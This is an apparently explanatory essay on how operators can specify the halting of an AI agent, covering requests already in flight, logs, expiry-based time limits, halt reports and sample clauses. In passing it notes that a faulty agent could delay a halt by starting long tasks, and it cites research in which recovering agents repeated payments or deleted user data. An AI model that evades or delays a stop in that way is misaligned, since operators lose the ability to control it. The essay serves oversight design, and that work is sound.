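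Some of the NCSC's other recommendations would help an operator deal with requests the agent had already sent. Logs of network traffic and proxy activity, protected against alteration, would show what the agent sent before the block. Each agent should also have its own identity, and outside organisations should be able to recognise its activity easily. A bank could then find one agent's payments, much as a trading firm must be able to trace an order to an algorithm, though whether the payments could still be stopped would depend on the bank.

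### Forty instruments and six places to stop

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. They are the EU AI Act, two Korean framework acts, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU act, the older Korean act and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. The others cover suspending a service or ending someone's use of it. California's act, for example, gives a provider 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has removed a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

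China's 2023 measures on generative AI come closest to distinguishing the stages of an action, although they deal with illegal content. A provider that discovers such content must stop generating it, stop transmitting it and remove it. The equivalent for an agent's payments would be to stop composing them, stop sending them and offset those already made. None of the provisions Perez describes applies this sequence to payments or other actions.

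Among the non-binding texts, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* of 2022 requires the company's developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn off features, and how long each change would take to reach every endpoint. An operator could similarly state the longest delay between pressing stop and the agent halting.

New legal powers would help only where the technology to stop a system exists. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI, and he resolved the models' disagreements over autonomous systems himself. A stop was possible but absent in 35 incidents involving autonomous systems, and 30 of these lacked the technology, not the legal authority. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles or robots, so this is weak evidence about agents that make payments.

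Perez also found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. Perez counts a stop as available if someone could have activated it, even if requests already sent would still have taken effect. The finding is therefore consistent with the argument that an operator can't rule out late commits.

Perez counts at least six places where an agentic system can be halted, and different parties usually control them. The table shows what each kind of halt would do to payment A, which is still in the queue.

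| Where the halt takes effect | Who usually controls it | Can payment A still go out? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Yes |
| The interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | No, unless the program finds another route |
| The server that runs the harness | Deployer or cloud operator | No, unless the harness restarts with its old queue |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | Yes |
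| The processors in those servers | Chip maker or regulator | Yes |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Yes, if the harness runs elsewhere |

No law in force names the servers, processors or power supply as places to stop a system, or provides for a halt in several places at once. None of the six halts can recall payment B. Perez summarizes their limits in a diagram: "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain."

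The first half of that remark is too broad if "pending" includes everything unfinished, because the harness can withhold payment A and the mail service can drop e-mail D until 10:30. Elsewhere Perez writes more cautiously that instructions already issued "may still be carried out". The second half is right, because stopping an agent doesn't reverse anything it has done.

Perez proposes giving a public agency emergency power over the companies that supply an agent's infrastructure, including the gateways that carry its requests to tools. A gateway run by another company could drop a payment that had left the operator but not yet reached the bank, so an order to that company could prevent some commits that the operator can't. The order would have to arrive while the payment was still at the gateway, and payment B's whole journey takes only 250 milliseconds. Perez's examples of companies that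 could receive such orders don't include banks or mail services, even though those are the companies that could still refuse a request when it arrives.

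## How to specify requests in flight at the halt

Protocols and laws mostly leave the handling of unfinished actions to the service that receives them, so an operator has to write its own rules. A usable specification needs a record of every request, instructions for handling each one, a time limit and a final report. No published standard combines these four parts. The combination, time limit and sample clauses proposed here are new, but most of the underlying mechanisms come from published work.

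### Recording a request before it leaves

The harness can list the requests in flight at the halt only if it recorded each one before sending it. If it records payment B only when the bank replies at 10:00:00.450, a list made at 10:00:00 will leave B out.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) identifies seven points at which software can interrupt an agent, from forming a plan to closing the audit record, and lists what the software must save at each. At the point where a tool call leaves the system, the software must save the call's content, an idempotency key and a checkpoint (a copy of the agent's state just before the call). Tallam calls this point "action commit", but it corresponds to initiation because the outside service hasn't acted yet.

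A halt requires three more fields: when the request was sent, the latest time at which it may commit, and whether the receiver's reply means that it has committed. The last field keeps e-mail D on the list even though the mail service has replied. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), a paper on how agents can recover from failures, proposes that external systems acknowledge when an effect is "durable and visible", not just that they have accepted a request. Until services do this, the operator has to fill in the field from each service's terms.

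The log should also distinguish "queued" from "sending". If the harness crashes while payment A is queued, the log shows that A was never sent. If it crashes just after writing "sending", the request may or may not have been sent. Joshi's harness didn't make this distinction after a crash, so it reported "outcome unknown" even for calls that had never started.

*L3M* (2026) describes another harness, in which only one process can write to the log. That process stores each record before anything the record authorises can leave the harness, so a restarted harness can repair the log no matter when it crashed. How durably the process must store the record depends on how the operator might stop the agent. Joshi points out that handing a record to the operating system protects it if someone kills the harness, but only forcing it to disk protects it from a power cut.

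### Why the record must survive a restart

Many agent systems recover from a failure by restoring a checkpoint. This restores the agent's state but not the outside world, so the agent can lose its record of an action that has already taken effect. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an attack on LangGraph. A user approves one invoice payment, and LangGraph saves a checkpoint. The next step sends the payment and then requests a receipt from a server that the attacker controls. The payment goes through, but that server returns an error, so the step never finishes and LangGraph saves no new checkpoint. When the agent recovers, the invoice appears approved but unpaid, so the agent pays it again.

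Wu and colleagues also ran ordinary benchmark tasks on five systems and found unrecorded external effects in 40 of 1,735 runs. Few of these tasks acted on outside services, so the rate could be much higher for an agent that pays bills. They then built 96 workflows that each made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, and caused a failure between the action and the checkpoint. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the checkpoint came first. The checkpoint-first recoveries went wrong because the checkpoint could show an action as complete when it had never happened.

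This isn't evidence against recording a request before sending it, because an entry that reads "sending, outcome unknown" doesn't mark the action as complete, and a restarted harness that finds it must check the outcome before doing anything else. Wu and colleagues themselves recommend durable records of effects, idempotency or transactions.

The log has to be stored outside anything that a rollback restores. If it were part of the accounts agent's 09:59:50 checkpoint, restoring that checkpoint the morning after the halt would erase payments B and C and request E from the log. The log must also record the halt, because Joshi warns that a crash marker, which tells a restarted harness to continue interrupted work, can survive a deliberate stop and cause the harness to resume the stopped work.

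In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested a system that records each action as in flight before sending it and checks the receiving system after a crash. Xu's system repeated no effects in 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, while each of three simpler systems repeated 117. When Xu removed the in-flight record and some related features, none of the 170 effects in one set of trials had a final entry on the agent's side. When Xu kept the record and switched off the checks, no effect happened twice, but all 100 crashes that followed an effect stayed unresolved.

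The operator can therefore use a record to identify which requests to ask about, but has to get the answers from the receiver. The receiving system Xu built for the test could answer such queries, but a black-box tool can't do so reliably. The full system also handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as one without safeguards.

### Choosing a treatment for each request

Payment B commits 200 milliseconds after the halt, too soon for anyone to decide how to handle it. The operator should therefore specify, before the agent starts, how each tool's requests in flight will be handled.

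| Treatment | What the harness does at the halt | What the receiver must do |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Discards the request | Nothing |
| Let finish | Waits for the outcome | Reply once it has committed or refused |
| Cancel and await the answer | Sends a cancellation and waits | Give a final answer |
| Refuse by fence | Tells the receiver to reject the run's requests | Check the fence when it commits |
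| Let expire | Waits until the request is too old to commit | Check the expiry time when it commits |

This list adapts several published schemes. Zhu and Wang classify work left over from a withdrawn authority, with separate categories for work blocked by a fence, expired work and work that committed before the fence. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes that a system ending an agent should cancel its requests in flight, revoke its access tokens and write a closing audit record. For calls it can't cancel, the system should record compensating actions or a limited plan for dealing with the effects.

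*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) implements one version of letting requests finish in Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages on several servers. Santos-Grueiro first withdrew a sender's permission and waited until every server had applied the change. A request that had already passed its permission check still added a message afterwards. Santos-Grueiro then built a gate that blocks new uses of the permission and reports the withdrawal as complete only after earlier requests have finished. In the test setup, the gate prevented late messages on the path studied without blocking unrelated requests.

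A fence works only if the confirmation comes from the place where requests commit. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tried to withdraw an agent's permission at eight gateways that controlled its tools. Two receivers each had to pass the withdrawal to four gateways. Both acknowledged and stored it, but a deliberate network fault cut one receiver off from its gateways, which then let through 112 of 225 calls in every round. An operator relying on the receivers' acknowledgements would have thought the fence was in place while half the calls still took effect.

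Stopping an agent can also start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that launches a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The operator should list such triggers alongside the requests in flight and disable them before stopping the agent. If a service has to keep running, a trusted replacement must take over first.

### Setting a time limit

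Once the record and treatments are in place, an operator can make a weaker promise than G2. Nothing is initiated after *H*, and only listed requests may commit after *H*, no later than *H* + *D*, where *D* is a length of time (unrelated to e-mail D). In symbols, every action *a* has *i*(*a*) ≤ *H*, and if *c*(*a*) > *H*, then *a* is on the list and *c*(*a*) ≤ *H* + *D*. If *D* is zero, the promise is the same as G1 and G2 together.

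*D* is simplest to calculate from an expiry time. If the harness sends a payment at time *s*, the payment is valid for *v* seconds and the bank's clock is at most ε seconds slow, the bank could commit it until *s* + *v* + ε. Every payment sent before the halt has *s* ≤ *H*, so none can commit after *H* + *v* + ε, and *D* = *v* + ε. If payments are valid for 2 seconds and the bank's clock is at most 0.3 seconds slow, *D* is 2.3 seconds.

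This calculation depends on four assumptions:

- The list includes every request that could still commit, and the harness sends no more after *H*.
- The bank checks the expiry time at the moment of commit, not when the payment arrives.
- The clock error never exceeds ε.
- An expired payment can't leave behind a job or a further request that commits later.

Zhu and Wang similarly accept an expiry as evidence only if the clock assumptions are proven and the expiry covers any work derived from the original permission.

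Fences and cancellations can end the wait sooner, but they don't limit how long it can last, because the message or its answer may never arrive. A bank's promise to decide within a second of receiving a payment doesn't limit the wait either, since the payment may arrive late. Each of these methods therefore also needs an expiry time.

Each tool should also have its own limit. Suppose the mail service drops any message that it hasn't sent within a minute of its scheduled time. E-mail D could then commit as late as 10:31, so a single limit for all tools would have to be at least 31 minutes. The finance director would learn very little about payments from that limit.

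No value of *D* is safe for a black-box tool, because a delayed request could always arrive later than *H* + *D*. Zhu and Wang reach a similar conclusion for withdrawn permissions. If a service can neither list all its pending work nor enforce a fence, no observer can always give a definite, correct answer.

### The halt report

The operator should issue a first report at the halt that lists the requests and their treatments, and a final report after the time limit that gives each request one of six marks.

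| Mark | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Never sent | The log has no "sending" entry and the harness has discarded the request |
| Refused | The receiver's final refusal, or proof that the request expired without committing |
| Cancelled with confirmation | The receiver's answer that the request will never commit |
| Committed before *H* | Proof of the commit, and proof that it came before the halt |
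| Committed after *H* | Proof of the commit, but no proof that it came before the halt |
| Unknown | None of the above |

A bulk request needs a mark for each part.

An "unknown" entry should also record whether the request may still commit. An expiry time can prove that request E will not commit from now on, without showing whether it already has. In that case, a reply of "no such payment" from the bank's up-to-date ledger shows that E has not committed and never will.

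Liu and colleagues fix the gateways, the calls and the length of the observation period in advance. They report a withdrawal as complete only if every gateway has confirmed it, the outcome of every expected call is known, and no forbidden effect occurred. A late confirmation can't erase a violation, and for Santos-Grueiro, neither can later compensation. In a halt report, payment B therefore remains "committed after *H*" even if the supplier returns the money the same day.

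The agent must not be able to edit this report, but if the agent resumes later, the model should be told what happened to each request. Joshi describes a stop that closed an open approval request. The model was told "denied, do not retry", although nobody had refused the request.

### Letting requests finish or cutting them off

Suppose the accounts agent is moving €10,000 between the firm's accounts at two banks through a payment company. This takes two requests, one to send the money to the company and one to have the company pay it into the second account. At the halt, the money has reached the company, but the second request is still in the harness's queue.

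If the harness withholds the remaining request, the €10,000 stays with the payment company, neither bank balance is as intended, and the firm may be unable to pay wages from the second account. Letting the transfer finish would avoid this, and people outside the firm may be relying on the transfer. European settlement law lets payment orders finish once they are in the system for a similar reason. Santos-Grueiro also argues that withdrawing a permission needn't stop all work under it, as long as the remaining work can't cause a forbidden effect.

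People often halt an agent because they no longer trust it, which is a reason to cut the transfer off. If someone has tricked the agent into using a thief's account number, finishing the transfer completes the theft, and the harness can't detect this from the request alone. A rule that always lets tasks finish would also let a faulty agent postpone a halt by starting long tasks.

A person can finish an interrupted transfer an hour later but may never recover money sent to a thief, so withholding is the better default for irreversible requests still in the queue. It is also the only choice that satisfies G1. If the second request had left before the halt, letting it finish would be consistent with both G1 and the time-limited promise, though a fence or cancellation would still be better after a suspected attack.

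The answer changes when the half-finished state is dangerous, such as when an agent has cancelled the firm's insurance but not yet bought a new policy. For planned halts, such as maintenance, the operator could write a separate rule under which the harness finishes named tasks before it accepts the stop. For emergencies, a safer approach is to design the task so that an interruption does little harm. For example, the payment company could return the €10,000 automatically if no second request arrives within an hour.

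### Refunds, queries and cancellations after the halt

To cancel e-mail D, someone has to send the mail service a message after ten o'clock. If the operator's software sends it, that message is a new initiation, so a strict reading of G1 forbids it. The strict reading helps auditors, who can treat any outgoing request after the halt as a breach. It also means that a retry from a faulty harness can't be mistaken for clean-up. But it would let the e-mail go out at 10:30 even though the operator could easily have stopped it, which defeats the purpose of the halt.

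A status query shouldn't change anything at the receiver. A cancellation changes the receiver's records, but only to prevent something the agent requested. A refund is a new movement of money with its own initiation and commit. The promise can therefore allow queries and cancellations for listed requests as stated exceptions, while still counting an automatic refund as a breach. Cancelling a hotel booking for a fee should be treated like a refund, because it creates a new charge.

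Researchers disagree about who authorises a compensating action, such as a refund. In Tallam's design, a policy that permits an action also permits its compensation if the conditions for the action later stop holding. A rollback restores an earlier checkpoint and runs a compensating action for each effect that has already committed. Tallam acknowledges that some effects, such as a sent e-mail, can't be compensated, and requires explicit authorisation in advance for the actions that cause them. Zhu and Wang treat compensation as a separate workflow with its own authorisation. Khan's guarantees for a stop don't cover compensation.

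Separate authorisation is safer after a halt. Tallam's rule would let software start moving money just when the operator has lost confidence in the agent. A refund for request E could also be wrong, because nobody knows whether E went through.

Letting the agent clean up after itself can also do harm. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, where an agent's code had failed after making some of its changes and the agent then tried to recover. Of 143 such recoveries, 30 did harm. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimated a rate of 24.6%. Twenty of the 30 repeated an earlier effect, and the others deleted the user's data or made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product. None of the 30 agents had repaired the harm by the end of its run.

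Most of these cases involved a shopping app, and many involved older models. The rate was 14.6% for models from 2025 and 2026, though nearly all of those cases came from one small model. Current models may well do better, but the operator already has reason to doubt a halted agent's judgement. Trofimov and Novikov recommend limiting what an agent may change during recovery. *Tracking State Footprints* suggests giving a fresh agent the record of partial effects to attempt the recovery. After a halt, such an agent could propose refunds for a person to approve.

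A small program without a language model can send the queries and cancellations. It should have its own credentials that allow only these requests. A person should approve refunds, and the log should record them as the operator's actions, separate from the halted run.

### The five requests and two sample clauses

The table applies the specification to the accounts agent. In the cooperative case, the bank enforces a two-second expiry time, its clock is at most 0.3 seconds slow, and both services answer queries and cancellations reliably. The bank has no record of request E.

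| Request | Treatment | Latest possible commit, cooperative services | Final mark, cooperative services | Final mark, black-box tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment A | Withhold | None | Never sent | Never sent |
| Payment B | Let finish, with an expiry time | 10:00:02.200 | Committed after *H* | Committed after *H* if the bank's reply is binding; otherwise unknown |
| Payment C | None needed | Already committed | Committed before *H* | Committed before *H* if the bank's reply is binding; otherwise unknown |
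| E-mail D | Cancel and await the answer | 10:31, if the cancellation fails | Cancelled with confirmation | Unknown, may still be sent |
| Request E | Let expire, then query | 09:59:59.300 | Refused | Unknown, may still commit |

The expiry time matters most for request E. E left at 09:59:57 and had expired by the time of the halt, so it could no longer commit and the bank's answer is final. With a black-box tool, the same answer would leave E's outcome unknown.

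A clause for payments through the cooperative bank could read:

> After the halt point *H*, the agent's run sends no payment requests. Only payments listed in the halt record may commit after *H*, and none later than *H* + 2.3 seconds. This limit assumes that the bank checks each payment's expiry time when it commits the payment, and that the bank's clock is no more than 0.3 seconds slow. After *H*, a separate program may send status queries and cancellations for listed payments. Refunds require a named person's approval.

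For a black-box tool, the operator has to leave out the time limit:

> After the halt point *H*, the agent's run sends no requests to this service. Requests listed in the halt record may still take effect, and the operator cannot say by when. The operator will report any request without a conclusive answer as "unknown", however much time has passed. It will not repeat or refund such a request unless a named person approves.
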